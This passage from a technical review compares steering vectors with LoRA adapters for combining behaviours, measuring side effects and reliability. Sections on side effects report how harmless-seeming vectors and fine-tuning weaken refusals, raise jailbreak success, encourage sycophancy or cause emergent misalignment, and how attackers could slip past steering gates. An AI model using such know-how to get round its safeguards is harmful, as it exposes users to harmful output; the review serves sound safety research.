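Next, they froze these embeddings and trained another one for "and". To ask for Spanish in 10 to 50 words, a developer places the "and" token between the Spanish token and the length token. Training made the model's probabilities match those it gave when both instructions were written out. The "and" embedding started as all zeros, and a penalty kept it roughly perpendicular to the behaviour embeddings so that it would not become a copy of one.

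The behaviour tokens were frozen, so the "and" token had to learn something about combining behaviours in general. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 62.1% with the behaviour tokens side by side, 66.4% with the model's ordinary embedding for the word "and" between them, and 76.9% with the trained token. Although Radevski and colleagues had trained the token only on pairs, it raised accuracy on unseen combinations of three behaviours from 33.2% to 59.5%.

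The tokens were more sensitive to order than written instructions were, with reordering three behaviours changing accuracy by an average of 25.5 percentage points for tokens and 18.1 for instructions. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth requirement in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the tokens did worse than instructions (53.5% and 64.4%), but using both gave 67.5%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, tokens were no better than instructions on unseen pairs (67.0% and 67.8%), but using both gave 76.3%.

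A developer trains the "and" token once, whereas jointly trained gates need another training run for each combination. An activation intervention with a similarly reusable component could avoid much of that repeated training, but Radevski and colleagues tested such a component only with input embeddings.

### Why the steering vectors and adapters scored so low

CAA's score of 1.6% is weak evidence about whether steering vectors can be combined. Radevski and colleagues computed and added every vector at layer 10 with a strength of 3, which they had chosen on single behaviours with a small validation set. They kept that strength for combinations, so two vectors with similar directions would have moved the activation about twice as far as one. The resulting text was broken, and even answers that met the requirements averaged 1.1 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.7 for merged adapters. There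 are also no scores for CAA on single behaviours, so the vectors may have failed even individually.

Giving each vector its own layer and strength can prevent this kind of collapse. When Kang and colleagues combined language and conciseness vectors in this way, Qwen2.5-14B scored high for most language pairs. Their task was easier, however, because a concise answer only had to be shorter than the unsteered one, not within a fixed word range. One of their examples of success is a German answer with the phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit", in which both articles are wrong.

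LM-Steer's low scores are weak evidence against combining activation interventions, for two reasons. First, LM-Steer stores each behaviour as a product of two thin matrices, like a LoRA. Radevski and colleagues added the thin matrices across behaviours before multiplying them, which creates the same untrained cross terms as it would with LoRA adapters. Second, LM-Steer was designed for looser preferences such as sentiment, so it was a poor choice for exact requirements.

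The adapters had a better setup, but probably not the best possible one. Radevski and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA for each behaviour on 50,000 examples, placed it only in the feed-forward blocks, and merged the adapters with a weighted average. With equal weights, each adapter would act at half strength in a pair and at a third in a combination of three, which could explain part of the fall from 81.5% to 58.4%.

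The labels "seen" and "unseen" are also misleading for merged adapters, because they refer to whether a combination was in the "and" token's training data. Merged adapters are not trained on any combination, so every combination is unseen for them. Their lower score on the "unseen" pairs therefore cannot show that they generalise worse to new combinations.

Accuracy dropped partly because the requirements were harder. Written instructions involved no training on these combinations either, and accuracy with them still fell from 90.7% to 71.8%. When instructed to follow one behaviour at a time, Qwen3-8B succeeded 94.8% of the time on the 11 seen behaviours and 81.6% on the other four. If success on each behaviour were independent, the expected accuracies for pairs would be as follows.

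- **Two seen behaviours:** 0.948 × 0.948 ≈ 90%
- **One seen and one unseen:** 0.948 × 0.816 ≈ 77%
- **Two unseen behaviours:** 0.816 × 0.816 ≈ 67%

The actual scores for instructions fit these figures well, so the difficulty of the individual behaviours can explain nearly all of the drop in those scores. Radevski and colleagues also mention a clash between requirements, since German capitalises all its nouns and one of the other unseen behaviours is title case.

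The adapters' accuracy fell by 36.7 points on the same pairs, almost twice the 18.9-point drop for instructions. Harder requirements therefore probably explain about half of the adapters' drop. The other half could come from interference from merging or from weak adapters for the four behaviours. Scores for each adapter alone would distinguish between these explanations, but Radevski and colleagues do not report them.

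### Steering vectors derived from adapters

In October 2026, Kunda and colleagues made a closer comparison by deriving steering vectors from LoRA adapters, so each vector came from the same training as the adapter it was compared with.

First-order steering starts with the original model, with all the adapters at strength zero. It calculates how quickly an activation would change if the strength sₖ of adapter k rose slightly. Averaging this rate over many prompts gives a vector for each adapter. The developer multiplies each vector by its adapter's sₖ and adds it like any other steering vector.

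First-order steering approximates merged adapters in two ways. Suppose two adapters with strengths s₁ and s₂ change one number in an activation by 3s₁ + 2s₂ + 2s₁s₂ for one prompt and by 5s₁ + 2s₂ + 2s₁s₂ for another. Steering drops the interaction term, 2s₁s₂, and averages the coefficients 3 and 5, so it adds 4s₁ + 2s₂ for both prompts. With both strengths at 1, the adapters would change the number by 7 and 9, but steering changes it by 6 both times.

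To reduce these errors, Kunda and colleagues developed HeRD-Merging, which adds a correction to the merged adapters. For two adapters the update is

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + ηs₁s₂R

The correction matrix R acts only when both adapters are on. Training adjusts R so that the merged model combines the adapters' effects on next-token probabilities by multiplying them. For example, if one adapter doubles a token's probability and the other triples it, the target is six times the original probability, before rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. A second stage then sets the size of the correction, η, to make the activations a nearly linear function of the adapter strengths, since first-order steering is accurate only under that condition.

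HeRD-Merging needs a correction for every combination of two or more behaviours, or four corrections for three behaviours and 1,013 for ten. The steering vectors derived from it also include extra vectors for these combinations, so vectors derived from plain task arithmetic are a better test of whether a developer can learn behaviours separately and add them together later.

### What the vectors lost compared with the adapters

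Kunda and colleagues tested three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They trained a rank-8 LoRA for each style in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-4-E2B, using answers that GPT-5.5 wrote in each style for about 10,000 conversations. They then generated 100 answers for each of the eight on/off combinations of the styles, and a classifier checked every answer for each style.

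The score for a style is the percentage of answers that show it, averaged over the four combinations that call for it, one of which is the style alone. An answer that should have both bullet points and archaic language can still count as a success for bullet points if the archaic language is missing. This measure is more lenient than that of Radevski and colleagues, which required every behaviour to appear.

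With steering at one layer, vectors from HeRD-Merging averaged 46.4%, vectors from task arithmetic 42.6% and CAA 27.4%. The best competing method was Linear-AcT, which fits a linear map between activations without the behaviour and activations with it. It averaged 30.3%. The lead of the vectors from merging over other steering methods came mostly from Qwen. On Gemma, vectors from task arithmetic scored 31.8% and Linear-AcT 31.3%.

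Merged adapters did far better, scoring 79.9% with HeRD-Merging and 78.2% with task arithmetic, but they acted at every layer. Kunda and colleagues also tried first-order steering at every layer, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the average adherence percentage for the versions based on task arithmetic.

| Model | Vectors at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Merged adapters at all layers |
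|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.4 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 32.6 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.8 | 33.7 | 68.5 |
| Average | 42.6 | 47.6 | 78.2 |

Steering at every layer closed more than half of the gap on Qwen, but it made Mistral worse and barely helped Gemma. On average, the adapters still led by about 30 points. The gap was similar with HeRD-Merging, whose vectors averaged 50.3% at all layers, compared with 79.9% for its merged adapters.

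The vectors fell furthest behind merged adapters on analogies. On Mistral, merged adapters produced analogies in 77.5% of the relevant answers, while vectors applied at all layers produced them in 0.3%. An analogy has to fit the question, so adding the same vector whatever the question may be a poor substitute for an adapter, whose effect depends on the input. The strength may also have been wrong, because Kunda and colleagues set it to 1 for every active vector. Steering at one layer produced analogies in 17.1% of the relevant answers on Mistral, which suggests that steering at every layer was too strong for this model.

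This is the best evidence so far that merging adapters works better than adding fixed vectors, because the merged adapters and the vectors both came from adapters trained on the same data. But the comparison covers only one way of deriving vectors, and fitted vectors might narrow the gap, since they did far better than averaged ones in the image models.

The comparison has other gaps. Kunda and colleagues used the settings published with each competing steering method, which may not suit these styles. They did not compare steering with prompting, although a request for bullet points is easy to write. Their classifiers detected only style, so the scores do not measure whether the answers were useful.

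### Comparisons that favour steering

Nguyen and colleagues' MAT-Steer, which trains vectors and gates for several behaviours together, beat merged adapters. The table shows Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy in per cent on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (ToxiGen) and bias (BBQ).

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
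| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| Separate LoRA adapters, merged | 53.3 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| Separate LoRA adapters, chosen by a router | 55.1 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| LoRA trained on preferences | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate written answers for five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. MAT-Steer's answers had the higher average rating in 74.35% of comparisons with merged adapters and 67.59% of comparisons with a prompt that contained examples.

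MAT-Steer trains its vectors jointly, which gives it an advantage over adapters that are trained separately and then merged. This probably isn't the only reason it did better, since it also beat the LoRA trained on preferences. Experiments on the truthfulness test suggest that avoiding unnecessary changes to good activations matters more than keeping the vectors perpendicular. The full method scored 61.9%. Its score fell to 57.4% without the penalty on unnecessary changes, and to 59.7% without the penalty on similar vectors. With only the main training objective, it scored 53.8%, about the same as merged adapters.

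The multiple-choice tests measured one behaviour at a time. They show that training for all three behaviours did not ruin any of them, but no answer had to display all three at once. The test with written answers comes closer to measuring composition, although the average can be high even if one quality drops. Other researchers had much less success with MAT-Steer on different behaviours, so its lead over merged adapters may not hold elsewhere.

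Adding vectors may be easier for personality traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that adding, subtracting and scaling trait vectors can match fine-tuning, with win rates of up to 91% on its own benchmark. Its trait vectors were approximately perpendicular. By contrast, the merged weight updates in *Personality Vector* gave much weaker control over five traits than over one until the researchers applied DARE. The two papers used different tests, so their scores do not show which method controls personality better.

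Perin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that steering vectors can be a good source of edits for merging. When they prompted Llama 3.1-8B to show one of three traits, subtracting an edit computed from a steering vector always suppressed the trait more than subtracting a fine-tuned task vector did.

| Trait score (0 to 100) | Prompted model | Computed edit subtracted | Fine-tuned task vector subtracted |
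|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Hallucination | 97.5 | 1.9 | 26.0 |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 14.6 | 32.3 |

These scores are for one trait at a time, and the fine-tuned vector had been much better at amplifying the evil trait. Still, a developer may be able to combine activation differences with weight merging, because activation differences can produce the updates that merging adds together.

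### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would use the same examples of each behaviour for the vectors and the adapters, and would repeat the comparison with different amounts of data, because small edits did best against LoRA when examples were scarce. Testing only with 50,000 examples per behaviour could miss the main advantage of steering, while testing only with 60 could make adapters look worse than they are.

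Both methods should also have access to the same layers. Researchers could restrict both to one layer or let both use all of them. If they compare a one-layer vector with an all-layer adapter, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the method or the number of layers. Each method should also get the same number of trial settings. The search for vectors should vary layers and strengths jointly, and the search for adapters should vary the merging method and the weight of each adapter.

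Steering vectors learned separately should be compared with adapters trained separately, and jointly trained gates with a LoRA trained on the same examples of the combined behaviours. Otherwise, one method can score higher because it was trained on the combination and the other wasn't.

The comparison should also include a prompt, and researchers should try as many versions of it as they try settings for each other method. In Radevski and colleagues' experiments, a strong prompting baseline outperformed their adapters on every type of combination.

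Finally, the researchers should report each behaviour alone before combining it with others. If two behaviours each succeed 90% of the time and do not affect each other, both should appear in about 81% of responses. A combined score of 60% would suggest interference in that case, but would be expected if each behaviour alone succeeded only 77% of the time. The combined score should count only responses that show every behaviour and still answer the question.

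Gurgurov and colleagues' 126 language-behaviour pairs would be a good place to start, because they already have scores for separate gates, joint gates and single behaviours.

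## Side effects on abilities and other behaviours

An intervention or an adapter can weaken a general ability, such as arithmetic or fluent writing, and can also shift another behaviour, such as sycophancy or the refusal of harmful requests. Direct comparisons give little support to Ostermann and colleagues' rating of steering as more specific than LoRA or full fine-tuning. Steering does less damage when a gate restricts it to the inputs that need it, but gates sometimes misclassify inputs.

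### Measuring preference and utility separately

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues used their common formula for steering and weight updates to compare side effects. They separate a model's preference for a behaviour from its utility, which is its ability to give a coherent and relevant answer of any kind. For each prompt they take two prepared answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same restaurant. The model gives the answer that shows the behaviour a probability P₊ and the opposite answer a probability P₋. Xu and colleagues assume that

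P₊ = u × p and P₋ = u × (1 − p)

where u is the probability of a valid answer and p is the probability that a valid answer shows the behaviour. Adding the two gives u, and dividing one by the other cancels it, which leads to two measures:

preference log-odds = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose that steering changes the two probabilities as follows.

| | P₊ | P₋ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
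|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.06 | 0.02 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ln(0.08/0.92) ≈ −2.44 |
| After steering | 0.03 | 0.001 | ln 30 ≈ 3.40 | ln(0.031/0.969) ≈ −3.44 |

The preference is ten times as strong as before, but the model has become less likely to give either answer, including the one the developer wanted. Utility is a rough measure because it counts only the two prepared answers, so a good answer that is worded differently counts as lost utility.

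Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRAs, and unrestricted updates to one weight matrix in a feed-forward block for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The targets were psychopathic tendencies, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. They then multiplied each trained change by a strength m, using both positive and negative values.

The curves had much the same shape for all three. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. Scaling up a weight update too far therefore damages the text in the same way as an excessive steering vector, which counts against the idea that steering is inherently less damaging.

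Similar shapes do not mean equal damage, because a strength of 1 means something different for each method. The best AxBench scores, which combine concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, don't consistently favour one method either. With the RePS training objective, the LoRA scored higher than the vector on Gemma (1.65 vs. 1.56) but lower on Qwen (1.40 vs. 1.64).

### Why strong changes damage the text

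Xu and colleagues suggest that training leaves a model's activations concentrated in a small region of all the vectors they could be, and that later layers can process only activations in or near this region. A small push stays close to it and a large one does not. They describe the loss with a factor D that is 1 at best and falls towards 0:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−k)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to its usual region, and L and k determine how quickly D falls on either side. Apart from a constant in each case, the utility log-odds are proportional to D(m) and the preference log-odds are (am + c)D(m), where a measures how well the push lines up with the behaviour and c is the starting preference.

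With m₀ = 0, L = 4, k = 1, a = 1 and c = 0, strengths of 1, 2 and 4 give D = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference terms of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 lowers utility and also weakens the behaviour, much as Ogasawara and colleagues found with their power-seeking vector.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But they have many adjustable constants, including separate ones for positive and negative strengths, so a close fit is not hard to get. Xu and colleagues also used the shape of the curves to infer the departure from the usual region, which they did not measure.

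The paper's most useful result for a developer may be its test of how well preference curves fitted on training examples predict results on new ones. For vectors, the average R² was between 0.53 and 0.88. For updates to a single matrix, it was between −3.79 and 0.27, and a negative value is worse than predicting the same average everywhere. A vector's effect at a given strength therefore seems easier to predict than a matrix update's, even if the vector does as much harm.

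### Eleven side effects at once

*AxBench* checks only whether a steered answer is relevant and fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models with eleven measures of side effects. These cover relevance and fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following formatting instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

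No steering method produced more of the target concept than prompting did without also having a larger average side effect. Even the gated vectors from *Steer Like the LLM*, which were applied at every layer and had outperformed prompting on AxBench, had side effects averaging 11% to 12% of each measure's range. The table shows changes on a scale from 0 to 2 for Gemma-2-2B with English prompts, with each method at its best overall strength.

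| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Gated vectors at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

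The LoRA produced more of the concept than the RePS vector and reduced relevance and fluency less. The gated vectors produced more of the concept than the LoRA but reduced relevance and fluency more. The averaged vector had the worst trade-off, losing nearly as much relevance and fluency as it gained in the concept. Full fine-tuning lost the most relevance, but its scores here cover 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the others.

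Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this test, because an answer about cooking becomes less relevant when it has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Methods that inserted more of the concept would lose more relevance. A vector for brevity would not necessarily cause this loss.

Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector eliminated these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the vector's particular direction and not from just any small disturbance.

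### How steering one behaviour moves others

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of other behaviours. It tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The methods were CAA, two that remove or reset an activation's component along a mean-difference direction, and two that add the main direction in which the example activations vary. The study targeted hallucination, social bias and refusal, suppressing refusal to see how easily a model's safeguards fail. It then tested each steered model on all the behaviours that the steering had not targeted, using 18 datasets in total.

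They call the unintended movement entanglement and compute it as

√(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over the datasets outside the target. If one of four scores falls by 10 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. A rise of 10 points gives the same figure, so entanglement measures movement and not harm.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and the model describing itself as human, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Entanglement for these groups exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Some individual changes were much larger than these averages. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much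 as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

The side effects also depend on how the developer computes the vector. In Llama, both CAA and a vector based on the main direction of variation reduced invented facts, but CAA made the model contradict a supplied text more often, while the other vector made it do so less often. A developer therefore has to test each vector on the model it will be used with, rather than rely on general findings about steering against hallucination.

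### How harmless vectors weaken refusals

Vectors with no obvious connection to safety can change how often a model helps with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added CAA vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent harmful requests directly and with two simple jailbreaks, one that forbade apologies and one that dictated the reply's opening sentence. Depending on the trait, steering raised the requests' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points.

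A steering vector's alignment with the refusal direction partly explains these effects. Earlier research had found this direction in the activations, where it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. On five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the two accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect under the jailbreak that dictates the opening. Vectors that pointed against refusal made the model more compliant, while those that pointed towards it made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship.

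Subtracting the part of the steering vector that points along the refusal direction helped less than the strong correlation would suggest. In Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the average change under the same jailbreak only from 20.6 to 17.4 points, and most other reductions were proportionally similar. Li and colleagues think that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component.

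Small overlaps could add up to a larger problem when a developer combines vectors. Ten vectors, each with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction and applied at strength 8, would together move the activation 8 units against refusal, as far as one vector pointing directly against refusal at strength 8. The safety audits tested one vector at a time, so they would not detect this effect. Gurgurov and colleagues found that losses in knowledge scores can grow as more vectors act together.

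Vectors for useful behaviours carry the same risk. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed a compliance vector to reduce needless refusals and another vector to produce JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended, but with the compliance vector Llama 3-8B also answered 38.5% of direct harmful requests, up from 2%. This is not very surprising, since they made the vector by reversing a refusal direction. The JSON vector is more worrying because it has nothing to do with compliance, yet it raised the share in Llama 2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak that rewrites its requests succeeded on Llama 2-7B 77% of the time without either vector, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

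Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few tokens of the answer, where steering changed the model's probabilities most. A refusal usually starts with an apology. If a vector makes the model start with a bracket or "Sure" instead, the model continues from that opening rather than refusing.

### Forgetting and misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also has both side effects, and its loss of existing abilities is called forgetting. Ordinary training optimises only for fitting the new examples, so the weights can drift away from values that other tasks need. Fine-tuning is not always worse than editing activations. In Yin and colleagues' knowledge tests, a LoRA did more damage than LoFiT's trained head edit but less than ITI's computed one.

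Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data are harmless. Xiong and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on common instruction datasets can weaken refusals. Siu and colleagues cite other cases in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened safeguards against toxic text, and training on human preferences encouraged sycophancy.

The most extreme side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in general. A likely reason is that a broad shift towards bad behaviour fits the training examples as well as a narrow rule does, and may be easier to learn. Herbster and colleagues repaired a damaged model with a single honesty direction, which supports this explanation.

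Steering and fine-tuning seem to cause side effects for a similar reason. Both move activations in a direction that produces the wanted examples but also affects other abilities and behaviours.

Developers can limit the damage from narrow training by mixing ordinary text into the training data, which teaches the model to keep its usual behaviour on such text. Steering needs another way to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

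### Steering only the inputs that need it

Conditional steering uses a gate to decide when a vector should act. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, make this decision once per prompt. They collect activations from prompts that need steering, such as jailbreaks, and find the few directions in which these activations vary most. For a new prompt, they subtract the average of the collected activations and compute

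s = (squared length along those directions) / (total squared length)

If only the first dimension belongs to the chosen directions, a prompt whose remaining vector is (4, 3) has s = 16/25 = 0.64, and one whose remaining vector is (3, 4) has s = 9/25 = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would steer only the first prompt. A softer version gradually reduces the steering strength for borderline cases.

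FineSteer also computes a vector for each prompt by mixing several stored ones. The table compares it with two methods that steer every prompt: BiPO, which trains one vector on preferences, and TruthFlow, which predicts a vector for each prompt. All scores are percentages. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest questions answered | MATH | GSM8K |
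|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, unmodified | 49.4 | 92.8 | 51 | 87 |
| BiPO | 99.0 | 8.4 | 3 | 16 |
| TruthFlow | 83.0 | 66.4 | 28 | 74 |
| FineSteer | 98.1 | 90.6 | 52 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 20.6 | 96.4 | 76 | 97 |
| BiPO | 99.7 | 7.2 | 36 | 41 |
| TruthFlow | 97.9 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| FineSteer | 99.3 | 96.0 | 75 | 95 |

Without a gate, a strong refusal vector can make a model much worse at mathematics, apparently in part because it refuses to answer. When Weng and colleagues removed the gate from FineSteer on Qwen, resistance to one jailbreak stayed at 97%, but the GSM8K score dropped from 95% to 34%.

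These collapses contrast with the tiny reasoning losses in *SteeringSafety*, but the two studies used different tests and very different steering strengths. *SteeringSafety* scored short and multiple-choice answers, and its standard setting discarded any vector that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. Removing that filter often more than doubled the entanglement. Reasoning survives mild steering, but there is no reason to expect it to survive steering at every strength.

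Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make a separate decision for every token at every steered layer. Their method, DSAS, works with any existing form of steering. If steering would change an activation h to T(h), DSAS changes it to

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

where the gate g is a number between 0 and 1. With h = (0, 1), T(h) = (4, 3) and g = 0.25, the result is (1, 1.5), a quarter of the way to the steered activation. The gate is a simple classifier that estimates how much the activation resembles those from unwanted text. It needs little data: 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones were enough to train it.

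To compare methods fairly, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set each one to the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. CAA alone reduced the toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 29.4% to 14.2%, and CAA with the DSAS gate reduced it to 9.8%. The MMLU score was 73.0% or 73.1% with or without the gate.

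They also steered a model away from bananas, as an inoffensive stand-in for toxic content. Given the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with plain CAA switched to writing about computer code. With DSAS it continued the story, even at twice the strength. But on a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model with DSAS produced nonsense about text files. A gate limits where the vector is applied, but the vector can do as much damage there as it would without the gate.

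### What a gate misses

Conditional steering can intervene on prompts it should leave alone. Siu and colleagues tested a method that steers only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, this kept the effect of unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement with other behaviours as the filtered version. For social bias, the method worked badly because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so it steered far too often.

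A gate can also fail to open when it should. Weng and colleagues point out that an attacker could write a harmful prompt whose activations have little in common with those of known jailbreaks, so the gate would never apply the protective vector. Their mathematics problems were also easy to tell apart from jailbreaks. The XSTest questions are harder to distinguish, and the gated Llama model answered about two percentage points fewer of them than the unmodified one.

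The gate works only if its layer separates the two kinds of input. If it does not, the DSAS classifier gives values around 0.5 for everything, and every token gets about half the intended steering strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe this as a safe fallback to ordinary steering, but it isn't very safe if a developer chose a high strength because they expected the gate to protect ordinary inputs.

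Even when conditional steering activates at the right moment, it cannot change one behaviour without affecting others that share the same activation direction. Conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made Llama 3.1-8B more biased and less resistant to harmful requests.

Gates also help little with behaviours that should always be present, such as short answers or a formal tone, because the vector then has to act on every input, including arithmetic problems. They are more useful against toxic text and jailbreaks, which are uncommon enough that a gate can leave most inputs alone.

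Errors also add up when a developer combines many conditional vectors. Suppose each of ten gates wrongly opens on 5% of ordinary prompts, independently of the others. About 60% of those prompts (0.95¹⁰) would remain untouched, and the other 40% would get at least one unneeded intervention.

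## Reliability across inputs, models and later training

A steering vector can fail even when a gate applies it to the right prompts. Before replacing adapters with vectors, a developer needs to know whether each vector works on individual inputs, carries over to new prompts and models, and survives further training. CAA vectors often shift the model's behavior the wrong way on about a third of inputs. They carry over to new prompts fairly well, but further training sometimes removes their effect.

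### Inputs that move the wrong way

A model's logits are its token scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, we can measure the model's preference for a behaviour as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A difference of 2 makes the first answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second. Suppose a vector changes this difference on five questions as follows.

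| Question | Before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | +4 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | +3 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The average rises by 1, and the model now prefers the wanted answer on three of the five questions instead of two. But the vector weakens the behaviour on two questions, and on question 4 it makes the model switch to the unwanted answer.

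Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation in detail. They computed CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer showing the target behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line, which should slope upwards if the vector works. For several behaviours, the line sloped downwards on almost half of the questions. These vectors were closer to useless than to harmful, because a vector with random effects would also shift the preference the wrong way on about half of the questions.

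Some of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, so that the wanted answer was "A" as often as "B". The vectors still worked better when the wanted answer had a particular label, and the better label differed between behaviours. This explained much of the variation for some behaviours and little for others. Free-text answers have no labels, so this bias may matter less in ordinary use.

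The effect of steering can also fade partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models away from their task and found that the models sometimes returned to it while the steering was still on. This happened in 3.8% of cases with Llama 3.3-70B and in less than 1% with smaller models, so it is a minor problem compared with inputs on which steering shifts the model's behavior in the wrong direction.

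Unreliable vectors are a greater problem when combined, even if they do not interfere with each other. If three vectors each push 30% of inputs the wrong way, and their errors are independent, all three push the right way on only 34% of inputs (0.7³).

### Predicting which behaviours will fail

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that two properties of the activations used to compute a steering vector predicted how well it worked. He used Llama 2-7B and 36 question sets, computing each CAA vector from 250 pairs of answers and testing it on 500 other questions.

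The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences averaged to produce it. For example, the differences (3, −1) and (1, 3) have the average (2, 1), and each has a cosine of 0.71 with it. The differences (3, −1) and (−2, 2) have the average (0.5, 0.5), with cosines of 0.45 and 0. The second pair mostly cancels out, so its average represents neither difference well.

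The other property is how well the vector's direction separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun measures each activation's position along that direction and computes

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions for answers with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give d′ = 4 and almost no overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give d′ = 1 and a lot of overlap.

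Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either measure had statistically significant correlations with larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. For the six behaviours easiest to steer, 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. For the six hardest, about half did. The individual differences averaged about twice the vector's length in the easiest sets and more than four times its length in the hardest. If all the differences in a set were equally long, these ratios would mean average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

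A developer can compute both measures before generating any steered text, so ruling out unsuitable behaviours this way takes little compute. But the measures only predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, not which inputs will fail. Braun also tested only one model and notes that correlation does not prove causation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) offers some support from sparse autoencoders, where geometric measures also best predicted how easily a feature steers the model.

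### Strength, direction or linear form

A vector can fail because its strength is wrong, because its direction is poor, or because no fixed vector can produce the intended behavior. A developer can fix the strength with a better search and the direction with better data or training. If no fixed vector works, the intervention has to depend on the input, as a gated vector or an adapter does.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of steering strength. It covers 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, across 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer made sense). As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The best range of strengths varied a lot between concepts and somewhat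 less between prompts, and some concepts had hardly any useful range between too weak and too strong.

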